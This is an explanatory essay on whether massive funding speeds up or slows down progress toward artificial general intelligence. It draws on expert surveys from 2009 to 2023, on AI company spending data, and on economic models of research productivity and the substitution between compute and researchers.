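# Does massive funding speed up or slow down progress toward artificial general intelligence?

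## What the question asks and what money can buy

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of human cognitive work. Most earlier AI programs did one job, such as playing chess or detecting fraud. Researchers have long disagreed about whether a very large budget would bring AGI sooner. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) describes a 2009 survey that asked 21 specialists about a hypothetical budget of $100 billion a year. Most thought the money would have no big payoff, and several thought it would slow the field down. The opposite view is that AI improves mainly when developers get more computing power and staff, both of which cost money. The largest technology companies have acted on that view, and their spending on AI now far exceeds $100 billion a year.

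### Three possible answers

Suppose AGI would take twenty years at some modest level of funding. If it took ten years with ten times the money, the extra funding would have sped up progress. If it took nineteen, the funding would have made little difference. If it took twenty-five, the funding would have slowed progress, which is the backfire claim.

Funding slows progress only if the elasticity of progress with respect to funding is below zero. This elasticity is the percentage by which the pace of progress rises when funding rises by one per cent. At an elasticity of 1, ten times the money gives ten times the pace. At 0.3, ten times the money gives about twice the pace, because 10 to the power 0.3 is roughly 2. Progress per dollar has then fallen to a fifth of its old level, even though the field is moving twice as fast. Figures for waste or falling productivity therefore cannot show on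 their own that money harms progress, though people often use evidence that money helps only weakly in this way.

To tell whether funding sped up or slowed down progress, one has to compare what happened with what would have happened at a different level of funding. When a large programme misses its goals, as critics say Japan's Fifth Generation computer project did, the failure shows that the money did not buy what its sponsors wanted. To have delayed the field, the money must also have damaged work that would otherwise have gone ahead, for example by turning good researchers into managers or drawing everyone to one approach while a better one went without students and jobs. The answer also depends on the time horizon. A budget could speed a field up for five years and slow it for the next ten if disappointed sponsors leave and the jobs they funded disappear.

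Progress also attracts money. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in 2022, and the following year the chipmaker Nvidia's AI-related sales rose more than fourfold, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Investors were responding to progress that had already been made. A chart of spending and capability rising together therefore doesn't show how much of the rise in capability was caused by the spending.

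### What a research budget buys

Compute, the computing power that developers use to train, test and run AI models, is the largest item in a modern AI budget. To train a model, developers run a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, over huge quantities of text, images or other data, and adjust the numbers when it makes errors. Models tend to get better when developers train them with more compute and more data, which is called scaling. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and training datasets about two and a half times.

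Money also pays for researchers, who run the training and find methods that reach the same performance with less compute. This is called algorithmic progress, and Bengio and colleagues put the gain at two to six times a year. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, combines the sources of growth into one figure for "effective compute". Each year, computing per dollar grows about 1.5 times, investment in hardware about 2.5 times, and algorithmic efficiency about three times. The product is 11.25, which the report rounds down to ten. All three factors depend on spending, not just investment in hardware, because chip designers draw salaries and researchers test new algorithms on expensive machines.

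A budget also buys data. Developers pay people to label examples, and they increasingly use compute to generate training material with AI models. They can also use compute in place of labour by having AI systems do part of the research. Finally, secure funding gives scientists time by letting them put aside teaching, grant applications or consulting work, and in a theoretical field that may be more valuable than any equipment.

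Epoch AI has split spending into these categories for Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, and for two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. The Anthropic figures come from press reports of its projections, and the figures for the other two come from stock-market filings.

| Share of spending | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
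|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for research and development | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for running models | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | included above | 27% | 15% |
| Total spending | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |

### Where money is lost on the way

Money has to buy inputs, the inputs have to become research effort (the useful work that remains after administration and waste), and that effort has to produce methods or models that bring AGI nearer. Some of the money's effect can be lost at each step.

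When many buyers compete for the same chips and researchers, part of any new money only raises prices and salaries. Epoch AI reports that the price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30 per cent in the early months of 2026, which means a fixed budget rents about 23 per cent fewer hours. It also mentions the enormous pay packages that Meta offered to top researchers in 2025. A researcher who changes employer for a higher salary adds nobody to the field. The supply of chips, though, has responded to demand. Companies installed 2.7 times as much new AI compute in 2025 as in 2024, while the capital spending of the big cloud companies grew by about 70 per cent, so rising prices have not absorbed all the new money. The supply of experienced researchers can't grow that fast, so rising prices probably absorb a larger share of spending on staff than of spending on machines.

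Several of the specialists in 2009 worried about administration, which is a small item in company accounts. OpenAI's general and administrative costs in 2024 were $907 million out of $12.48 billion, or 7 per cent, according to Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, which drew on audited documents. ProPakistani's *OpenAI Suffered 8x More Losses in 2025* (2026) puts them at $1.57 billion out of $34 billion in 2025, or under 5 per cent, so the share fell while total spending nearly tripled. But this accounting line covers things like finance and legal staff. It excludes the hours that scientists spend in meetings or writing reports for a sponsor, which were closer to what the specialists feared.

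Developers also spend money on work that leads to no product. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final runs behind released models took only 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's research compute budget in 2024, and 22.6 and 12.3 per cent of the budgets at MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest went on smaller trial runs, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. Most of this is not waste, since a developer has to find out which ideas work before committing to a full run. Some compute is wasted when chips stand idle between experiments, jobs fail or programmers stop to find bugs. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a failed experiment was instructive or careless.

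Several laboratories working on the same problem in secret will also repeat each other's experiments. Economists treat this as part of the parallelisation penalty, the loss that arises when many people work at once and duplicate or wait for each other's work. If followers could learn what works from the leaders, they could skip much of the exploration and put a larger share of their compute into final training runs. Denain and Wu looked for this pattern but call the evidence inconclusive. MiniMax fits it and Z.ai does not, and the data cover only three companies, with wide margins of error.

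The last loss does not appear in any accounts. A well-run team with plenty of machines can do good work on an approach that never leads to AGI. Researchers may learn only decades later whether their field's main approach was one of these, which makes progress hard to measure.

### Why progress has no agreed unit

Nobody knows how far away AGI is, so researchers can't measure what fraction of the distance has been covered. They use stand-ins instead, most commonly scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. Scores are easy to collect, but they can't rise above 100 per cent, and a model may have been trained on the questions. Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evaluation gap" between test results and usefulness in practice. In one study, an AI agent wrote working code, but people still had to do considerable work on its documentation, formatting and quality before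 a real project could use it. To compare models across many tests, researchers also use benchmark stitching, which converts different models' results on different benchmarks to a common scale.

Another stand-in is the length of task that an AI system can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. This measure has no ceiling and means something outside the test, but it depends heavily on the success rate required. Bengio and colleagues report that in early 2026 the best systems could complete software tasks of just over two hours with a 50% success rate, but only 25 minutes with an 80% success rate. At the 80% rate, the length had doubled roughly every seven months over the previous six years. The tasks come largely from software, so they don't establish whether the same trend holds for running a laboratory or a company.

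The third measure in common use is compute saved, meaning how much less compute a developer now needs to reach a fixed level of performance, such as the 2012 score of the image-recognition program AlexNet. For AlexNet's score, Genewein and colleagues give a reduction of about threefold a year. The measure is useful here because it separates better methods from bigger machines, but reaching an old level of performance with less compute is different from reaching a new one.

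The answer to the funding question can depend on the unit used to measure progress. If extra money lifts a benchmark score from 80 to 88 per cent, there are 10 per cent more correct answers and 40 per cent fewer errors, so the calculated elasticity depends on which measure is used. The unit also matters over longer periods. Exponential growth in effective compute gives only steady progress if each equal step in capability takes ten times the effective compute of the one before, but it gives exponential progress if capability rises in proportion to effective compute. Genewein and colleagues think a definitive answer is impossible.

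All these measures are also biased because they record only how well the funded approach is doing. An idea that nobody pursued because the jobs were elsewhere has no benchmark score, so the delay that the backfire claim describes could last for years while every measure improved.

### Spending in 2009 and now

In the survey, all of the $100 billion a year was to go to AGI research and development. US consumer prices have risen by roughly half since then, so the equivalent today is around $150 billion a year.

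Five companies plan capital spending of as much as $828 billion in 2026, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Amazon plans to spend $220 billion, Google's parent Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta up to $145 billion, and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, up to $88 billion. Several banks expect AI capital spending to reach $1 trillion in 2027. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) finds that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (International Business Times Australia) reports that the four companies' total for the year is about three times that of 2024 and that most of it goes to AI.

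These sums are much larger than anything the specialists had in mind, but they are capital spending, which pays for data centres, chips and other equipment. Much of that equipment serves ordinary business. Google rents machines to outside customers, and Meta uses its own to choose what people see on Instagram. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most resources (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta) together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

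A single training run is cheap by comparison. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the compute for a leading model costs about $500 million, and they expect the next generation to cost $1 billion to $10 billion.

The developers' own accounts come closer to what the survey asked about. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that at most 27 per cent of it served paying customers, down from up to 44 per cent a year earlier. At least 66 per cent went on training, research and the company's own use of its models. OpenAI spent $19.18 billion of its $34 billion in 2025 costs on research and development, and TechSpot reports that $10.59 billion of that went to Microsoft, one of its suppliers of computing. Serving customers now also pays for much of Anthropic's research, since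 the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, nearly twice its compute bill.

Future commitments are even larger. Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion, almost all of it on computing, equipment leases and data centres, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* reports that only about $70 billion is due within twelve months and that some payments run to 2045. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver in full, though Anthropic will share that capacity with customers too.

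OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI together may be spending near $100 billion a year on research, including salaries. That matches the amount the survey imagined before adjusting for inflation, but probably falls short of it afterward. The total is a rough estimate because no company publishes the figure needed. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. In 2025, a little over half of its compute spending went to research, based on Epoch AI's figure of $9 billion for research compute and a reported total of $16 billion. The same share in 2026 would be about $28 billion. Anthropic was spending at least $12 billion a year on research compute in the first half of 2026, and the rate was rising. Google's laboratory may have as much compute as OpenAI, while Meta's and xAI's probably have less.

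## What AI researchers say when asked

The figure of $100 billion a year comes from a questionnaire that Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel gave to participants at AGI-09, a conference for AGI specialists held in Washington DC in March 2009. Later surveys had far more respondents, who were asked about funding in different ways and viewed it much more favourably.

### The 2009 survey

Of the 21 people who answered, eleven worked at universities: six doctoral students, four faculty members and a visiting scholar. Three led research at independent AI organisations and three at information technology organisations. Two were researchers at major corporations, one was a senior administrator at a non-profit, and one was a software patent attorney. All but four said they were actively doing AI research.

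Baum (2010), in *Artificial General Intelligence Research Page*, explains that the team adapted the questionnaire from earlier studies of expert judgment, chiefly one about the effect of airborne particles on the climate. Participants estimated when an AI system would reach four milestones: passing the Turing test (conversing well enough to be taken for a human), solving problems as well as a third grader (aged eight or nine), doing science worthy of a Nobel prize, and surpassing the human level. For each milestone, they gave a best guess and a range of dates with probabilities, first assuming no special funding and then assuming $100 billion a year for AGI research.

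The median participant saw a 10 per cent chance that AI would pass the Turing test by 2020, a 50 per cent chance by 2040 and a 90 per cent chance by 2075, according to *AGI-09 Survey*, a summary by AI Impacts, a research group that collects AI forecasts. Assuming an extra $100 billion in funding moved the predictions by only a few years. However, because of a typing error, some participants read $1 billion instead of $100 billion. The result therefore mixes answers about two budgets and may understate the effect participants would have expected from the larger one.

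Even so, a few years is a small effect for such a sum. In 2009 the median date of 2040 was 31 years away. If the money had brought it forward by three years, the average pace of progress would have been about 11 per cent higher. Suppose AGI research was already receiving $100 million a year, an invented and probably generous figure. The budget in the question would then have been a thousand times larger, and the elasticity of progress with respect to funding would be ln 1.11 / ln 1,000, or about 0.015. On those assumptions, doubling the budget would have raised the pace by about 1 per cent.

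### Why the participants doubted the money

Several participants went further and said massive funding would slow the field because "many scholars would focus on making money and administration" instead of research. Another expected it to bring corruption and, in the long term, the oppression of dissenting views. These two reasons support the backfire claim most directly. A theorist who has to manage a hundred staff may never finish the theory. Corruption would take longer to do damage, and would most harm people whose ideas the well-funded groups reject.

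Most of the other reasons imply only that money would help very little. Many participants thought AGI needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few dedicated, capable researchers. If so, hiring more people wouldn't produce more breakthroughs, but it wouldn't stop those few from working either. Another participant expected developers to build AGI with tools that grow out of earlier tools, and thought these would need time to mature even in a crash programme. That would limit how much any budget could speed up progress.

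Many participants also feared that funders would choose the wrong projects. If a sponsor pays people from outside the field to pursue a poor approach, the main loss is the money, but if it hires researchers away from a better approach, the field makes less progress than it would have without the funding. Several pointed to well-funded efforts that had followed a single paradigm and failed, including Japan's Fifth Generation project.

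Several participants recommended giving modest sums to a variety of groups with different approaches instead of funding one "Manhattan Project". This was sensible advice, because the participants disagreed about which techniques would lead to AGI. When Goertzel and colleagues asked them, no specific technique won strong support from more than a few people, although a strong majority favoured designs that combined several. A sponsor who backed one technique would have gone against the views of most participants. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), the journal version of the results, describes the experts as sceptical of massive funding "especially if it is concentrated in relatively few approaches", so at least part of their objection was to how the money would be spent.

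Some of those involved had much smaller budgets in mind. A participant whom Ben Goertzel and colleagues had quoted on the Turing test wrote in an April 2010 blog post that $100 billion was "a little rich". This participant thought the right people could build AGI in ten years for well under $500 million. But a government would struggle to identify those people, so the participant proposed spending $2 billion to $4 billion over the decade. Many teams would start with $10 million to $30 million each, and the most promising would get more as results came in. By this estimate, not knowing whom to fund raises the cost at least four to eight times. Goertzel's own figure was lower still, about $3 million a year. A decade later, Goertzel still named lack of funding as a main obstacle, according to Mind Matters' *Are We on the Cusp of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)?* (2020), while accusing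 Google and OpenAI of wasting resources on intellectual dead ends.

Goertzel and colleagues argue that the sceptics were very likely sincere, because they were the people who would benefit most from more funding. Researchers seldom talk down their own grants, but it's not obvious that these researchers would have benefited. A programme of $100 billion a year would have attracted the biggest universities, defence contractors and technology companies. A doctoral student or the head of a small institute might have ended up working for one of them, on somebody else's approach. Modest grants to many different groups, which several participants recommended, were more likely to pay for the kind of work these researchers were already doing. Their advice may still have been sincere, but it didn't go against their interests as clearly as the argument requires, and sincere people can also be wrong about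 what money would do.

### How much progress would half the funding have cost?

For its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers how much less progress in AI capabilities they would have expected over the previous ten years if academic and industry laboratories had received half as much funding. The median of 68 answers was 40 per cent less. Each participant answered three questions chosen at random from a set of five, and the other four covered researcher effort, training data, algorithms and the cost of hardware.

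AI Impacts repeated the survey six years later as the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. It contacted about 4,271 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences, and 738 replied. The median estimate was that halving funding would reduce AI progress by 35 per cent.

To turn that answer into an elasticity, assume that progress follows a power law, meaning that it is proportional to funding raised to some fixed power ε. Halving the funding then multiplies progress by 0.5 to the power ε. A loss of 35 per cent leaves 0.65 of the progress, so

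ε = ln 0.65 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.62.

With an elasticity of 0.62, doubling the funding would give about 1.5 times the progress (2^0.62). The 2016 median gives an elasticity of 0.74, which would raise that to about 1.7 times. The table applies the same conversion to the other inputs.

| Input | Median loss, 2016 | Median loss, 2022 | Elasticity, 2016 | Elasticity, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the funding | 40% | 35% | 0.74 | 0.62 |
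| Half the researcher effort | 30% | 25% | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Half the work on training data | 40% | 50% | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Half the algorithmic progress | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Smaller fall in hardware costs | 50% | 60% | 0.50 to 1.00 | 0.66 to 1.32 |

The hardware figures are ranges because AI Impacts asked about a smaller fall in the cost of computing rather than a simple halving. It told participants that the cost had fallen by a factor of 20, and asked them to imagine that it had fallen by a factor of only 5, which is about half as far on a logarithmic scale (ln 5 / ln 20 is 0.54). In that scenario, a dollar would have bought the same amount of computing at the start of the period but only a quarter as much by the end, so the average gap on a logarithmic scale would have been a factor of two. The 2016 answer implies an elasticity of 0.5 using the final gap and 1.0 using the average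 gap. The raw medians suggest that hardware mattered more than funding in 2016, but the elasticity based on the final gap suggests that funding mattered more.

An answer of 50 per cent to the algorithm question is also weak evidence about the effect of money. Better algorithms are part of what researchers mean by progress, and no sponsor can buy them directly.

The 2022 medians imply that halving all funding would reduce progress less than halving the work on training data alone, even though funding pays for that work. One possible explanation is that a laboratory with half its budget can choose what to cut, and would presumably protect whatever mattered most. The five questions also went to different random groups, of between 59 and 71 people in 2016, so small differences between the medians may be due to chance.

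An elasticity of 0.62 is far higher than the 0.015 in the 2009 example. The 2009 participants gave dates for particular milestones, while the later ones estimated general progress in AI. The later participants had also seen neural networks improve for a decade with more data and computing. The changes in funding differed greatly in size too. If an elasticity of 0.62 held up to a thousandfold increase, it would shrink the 31-year wait to about five months, which is hardly believable. Returns must fall off somewhere between a doubling and a thousandfold increase, but AI Impacts asked only about a halving, so its results don't show where.

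The wording also makes the surveys a poor test of the backfire claim. Participants had to state how much *less* progress they would have expected, with no obvious way to answer that less funding would have led to more progress. Still, at least half of those who answered the funding question in 2022 estimated that progress would have been at least 35 per cent lower, so they can't have thought that funding had held AI back over the previous decade.

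In 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues repeated the five questions in a survey of 2,778 researchers from six leading conferences and journals, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). This time participants thought progress would have suffered most from the smaller fall in hardware costs and least from halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress. They still gave all five inputs substantial credit. Grace and colleagues take the fairly even spread of answers as evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the main driver of AI progress, although the hardware question again did not involve a true halving.

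They also warn that far more people than expected answered 0 or 100 per cent, which suggests that some misunderstood the question. For example, someone who thought an input made no difference might have written 100 to mean that all the progress would have remained. A few such mistakes would have little effect on the median, but many would distort it. The elasticity of 0.62 comes from the 2022 survey, but its participants answered almost identical questions and could have made the same mistake. The figure is best read as a rough sign that these researchers expected a large but less than proportional return on funding.

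The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025) reports that 60 per cent of researchers surveyed in 2023 had seen faster progress in the second half of their time in their area, and only 17 per cent in the first half. The 2016 and 2022 surveys gave similar results. AI budgets were growing over much of this period, so most researchers saw progress speed up as funding rose. Hardware and other things were also improving, though, and researchers may remember recent advances better. Still, if funding was doing serious short-term damage to progress, most of the researchers surveyed had not noticed it.

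### What researchers would buy with more money

Most AI researchers in a 2022 survey were short of skilled people and data more often than computing power. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports 410 complete and 123 partial replies from researchers in the United States, about two-thirds of them academics. Asked about the project they considered their most significant, 90 per cent rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to its success, compared with 52 per cent for large amounts of computing power and 51 per cent for unique data.

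Gelles and colleagues also asked participants what they would spend the money on first if their current project's budget doubled. About half would hire researchers, programmers or engineers, roughly a fifth would buy compute, and a similar share would collect or clean data. Over the previous two years, participants had rejected or abandoned projects for lack of data or people more often than for lack of compute.

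These answers partly support the 2009 participants, who also thought capable people were the scarce resource, but the researchers in 2022 expected to be able to hire more of these people. One laboratory with a doubled budget can do that, but if every budget doubled at once, much of the money would go into higher salaries. The survey answers are therefore a better guide to the effect of a single grant than to the effect of massive funding on the whole field.

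The survey answers are also a poor guide to the companies that train the largest models. Participants who already used a lot of compute were more worried about getting enough of it, and more likely to have changed their plans for lack of it. Few participants were at the top of the range, so Gelles and colleagues grouped together everyone who had used more than 50,000 GPU-hours on a project. A GPU-hour is an hour's work by one of the chips that train AI models. At $4 per GPU-hour, a $500 million training run uses 125 million GPU-hours.

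Participants gave compute much more credit for the progress of AI as a whole than for the success of their own projects. These answers could both be right if a few very large projects produced much of the field's progress while most researchers worked on smaller ones. Fifty-nine per cent strongly agreed that more compute had driven progress over the past decade, the most for any of five factors, while 31 per cent strongly agreed that better algorithms had. For the next decade, the figures were 40 per cent for compute and 53 per cent for algorithms. Gelles and colleagues also cite a 2019 survey by Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, in which most experts predicted that unlimited compute would increase progress by 50 per cent or more.

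When Gelles and colleagues asked what the government should provide, 325 participants chose grants and 268 chose computing resources. One participant said that "government is generally bad at predicting what resources will be needed" and that researchers should decide for themselves. Others wanted support to go to a wide variety of people, not only famous ones. These worries about misdirected funding resemble those of 2009, but these came from people who mostly welcomed more public funding.

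### Doubts about scaling

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked its community in the winter of 2024–25 whether current methods would lead to AGI. TechSpot reports that 76 per cent thought it unlikely or very unlikely that adding more computing power and data to current models would be enough. The survey accompanied a study by 24 experienced researchers. According to AAAI (2025), 67 per cent of the 475 respondents were mainly affiliated with universities and 19 per cent with corporate research. About a fifth of all respondents were students.

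News reports give the 76 per cent as a share of all 475 respondents, but it may come from a smaller group, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Just over 55 per cent chose reasoning, for instance, and 31 per cent chose robots and other AI systems with bodies. People who chose AGI may have held stronger views about it than the rest.

Someone can doubt that scaling alone will produce AGI and still believe that a large budget would bring it sooner. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that the panel's researchers found current systems weak at long-term planning, unable to learn continuously and without the structured memory of events that people have. Developers can spend money on those problems as well as on larger training runs. The complaint is more about where the money goes than how much is spent. Stuart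 Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who contributed to the report, told *New Scientist* that the vast investments in scaling seemed misplaced.

Many respondents also expected a bigger role for methods that were getting much less attention. In the AAAI survey, about 62 per cent of those who answered put the share of symbolic techniques, which work with explicit rules and logic, needed for human-level reasoning at half or more. If they were right, a budget devoted almost entirely to scaling neural networks would leave a large part of the problem unaddressed. The same fear about betting on a single approach was raised in 2009, when far less money was at stake. This would be a reason to spend the money differently, but it would be a reason to spend less only if the dominant approach was drawing people and resources away from the others.

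### How reliable are these opinions?

Researchers know from experience whether they dropped a project for lack of data, but their answers about funding are educated guesses, even about the past, because none of them has seen what the whole field would have done with half the money.

Small changes in wording can shift these estimates by many years. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Participants who named the year by which they saw an even chance of this put it 17 years away. Others estimated the probability for fixed future years, and their answers implied an even chance only after 34 years. This 17-year difference is several times larger than the shift that participants in 2009 expected from $100 billion a year. The 2009 participants gave dates both with and without the funding, so a general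 tendency to guess early or late would partly cancel out when the dates are compared. But 21 people are too few to measure an effect of a few years with confidence.

Recent events can also change opinions quickly. Researchers' combined forecast of when such machines would have a 50% chance of existing barely moved between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, from 2061 to 2060. In the 2023 survey, after the release of ChatGPT, it moved 13 years earlier, to 2047.

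Grace and colleagues found that participants in surveys after 2016 gave later dates than the 2016 participants had for 15 of 18 narrower tasks, and earlier dates for the other three.

If researchers misjudged how fast AI would advance, they may also have misjudged the effect of funding, but the first mistake wouldn't prove the second. A researcher could be wrong by decades about when machines will outperform people at every task and still be roughly right that halving the funding would have cut the field's progress by about a third.

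## Models of how research spending turns into progress

Economists have a standard equation for how research effort turns into progress, and AI forecasters have adopted it. The equation also helps show what would have to go wrong for extra funding to slow a field down.

### The research equation

The economist Charles Jones published the underlying model in 1995 to explain economic growth. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply it to AI laboratories:

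dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ

Here A is the quality of a laboratory's methods, which doubles when better methods halve the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the speed at which A rises. K is the compute the laboratory uses for research, and L is the labour of its researchers. The function F combines K and L into research effort, and the constant θ sets the overall productivity of research.

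The exponent λ is the parallelisation penalty. When λ is 1, doubling research effort doubles the pace, but when it is 0.5, a laboratory needs four times the effort to double its pace. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses economists' nickname for the penalty, "stepping on toes".

The exponent φ describes how past progress affects new progress. Each percentage gain in A makes the next one easier to find if φ is above 1, and harder if φ is below 1. For example, if φ is 0.5 and a laboratory's methods become four times as good, the same research effort makes A grow at half its old percentage rate. Tadepalli gives two examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*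 (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that φ is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, so firms there need ever more research to keep improving at a steady rate. Studies of software and AI algorithms also put φ below 1.

A given percentage increase in research spending saves less time if spending was already growing fast. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research inputs at leading AI laboratories have been tripling each year, as has the efficiency of their algorithms. At that rate, research effort doubles every 7.6 months. A laboratory that doubled its effort overnight, and then kept growing at the same rate, would eventually develop its methods 7.6 months earlier than it otherwise would have. In a field where effort grows by 10 per cent a year, the same doubling would save more than seven years.

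### How well staff and chips replace each other

Massive funding rarely buys staff and chips in equal proportions, because one is usually harder to get. Its effect on progress then depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is zero, neither can replace the other, just as a taxi firm earns nothing from a car without a driver or a driver without a car. When σ is infinite, a fixed amount of compute can always do the work of one researcher. Economists call two inputs complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

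Whitfill and Wu use a common formula for F that covers the whole range:

F = [γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

γ, which lies between 0 and 1, is the weight on compute. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ · L^(1−γ). The table shows how research effort changes when the two inputs have equal weight and start in balance, and a laboratory then buys more of only one.

| σ | One input doubled | One input × 10 | One input × 100 |
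|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 2.58 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 35 |
| Infinite (perfect substitution) | 1.5 | 5.5 | 50.5 |

Whether σ is 1 or infinite makes little difference for a doubling but a great deal for a hundredfold increase. If σ is 0.5 and the supply of chips stays the same, adding researchers can at most double the research effort.

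### Evidence from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from how laboratories spent their money. In the formula, σ is the percentage by which compute per researcher rises when wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute. They collected 27 observations, each covering one laboratory in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that decade compute became much cheaper relative to researchers. If compute substitutes well for researchers, a laboratory that wants to keep its costs down should respond by buying much more compute per researcher.

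The estimated elasticity of substitution between staff and chips was 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. A laboratory that could buy chips but not hire good researchers, or hire researchers but not get chips, would still get a lot of research for its money.

Researchers may need to test an idea on a model nearly as large as the best existing ones, and each such test takes more compute as models grow. Whitfill and Wu's second calculation therefore replaces research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute it uses for training. The resulting estimate of σ is −0.10. The model does not allow a value below zero, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

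The two results differ because a unit of compute became cheaper, while a near-frontier experiment became more expensive, with its price rising faster than wages. In both versions, wages made up a shrinking share of total spending. When firms spend a growing share of their money on something, they are probably using it to replace something else if its price is falling, but they probably can't do without it if its price is rising.

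With σ near zero, a laboratory that only hired people would find better methods no faster, because the new researchers would have no compute for their experiments. Buying only chips would stop helping once the chips could run more experiments than the researchers could design. More chips might not even increase the number of experiments. If the laboratory doubles both the size of its models and the compute for testing them, it can run the same number of near-frontier tests as before. The larger models might well be more capable, but the search for better methods would not speed up.

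Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every laboratory and year. The number of near-frontier experiments, one of the two inputs in the second version, is therefore constant in their data. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that final training runs took only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, which suggests that the ratio was far off. This would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. The first result also depends on how one calculates the price of compute. One alternative method lowered σ from 2.58 to 0.89, which would make staff and chips weak complements.

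In the 2026 paper, written with Cunningham, Whitfill and Wu call their earlier findings inconclusive. They propose giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute and measuring what each team achieves. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

We can estimate the effect of a small budget change without knowing σ. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a laboratory spends its money efficiently, a small percentage increase in one input raises research effort by that percentage multiplied by the input's share of spending. In 2025 Anthropic put 42 per cent of its spending into research compute and up to 30 per cent into staff. If we exclude the compute that served customers and count all staff as researchers, 10 per cent more research compute would have raised Anthropic's research effort by about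 6 per cent, and 10 per cent more staff would have raised it by about 4 per cent.

### Why the equation rules out the backfire claim

In this equation, more input never slows progress. Because λ is positive, more research effort always raises the pace, however severe the penalty. Even if λ were 0.1, ten times the effort would raise the pace by 26 per cent. When σ is zero, extra staff without more chips don't change the pace. Using up the easy ideas can't reverse the effect either, because although a well-funded field may reach the hard problems sooner and then improve at a slower percentage rate than a poorer field that still has easy ones left, its methods will still be better.

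Duplication and diminishing returns alone therefore cannot support the claim that funding backfires. Funding can delay a field only by causing something that the equation does not include.

Massive funding could slow progress if a long cut follows it. In the model, progress depends on the total effort over the years, after the parallelisation penalty. If λ is 0.5 and sponsors double a field's research effort for five years, the field makes as much progress as it would have made in 7.1 years at the old level, a gain of about two years. If the sponsors are then disappointed and reduce effort to half the old level, the field loses about 0.3 years of progress every year relative to steady funding. After seven years of this the gain is gone, and the field falls behind where steady funding would have put it.

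### More staff with less time for research

The 2009 participants worried more about administration. Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers who spend all their time on research. Its budget doubles, it hires another 100, and everyone now has to attend meetings and write reports for the sponsor. If these tasks take 30 per cent of each person's time, the 200 researchers do the work of 140, and with λ at 0.5 the pace of progress rises by 18 per cent. Progress slows only if administration and waste take up more than half of everyone's time, since the 200 would then do less research than the original 100. The value of λ changes the size of the effect but not this threshold.

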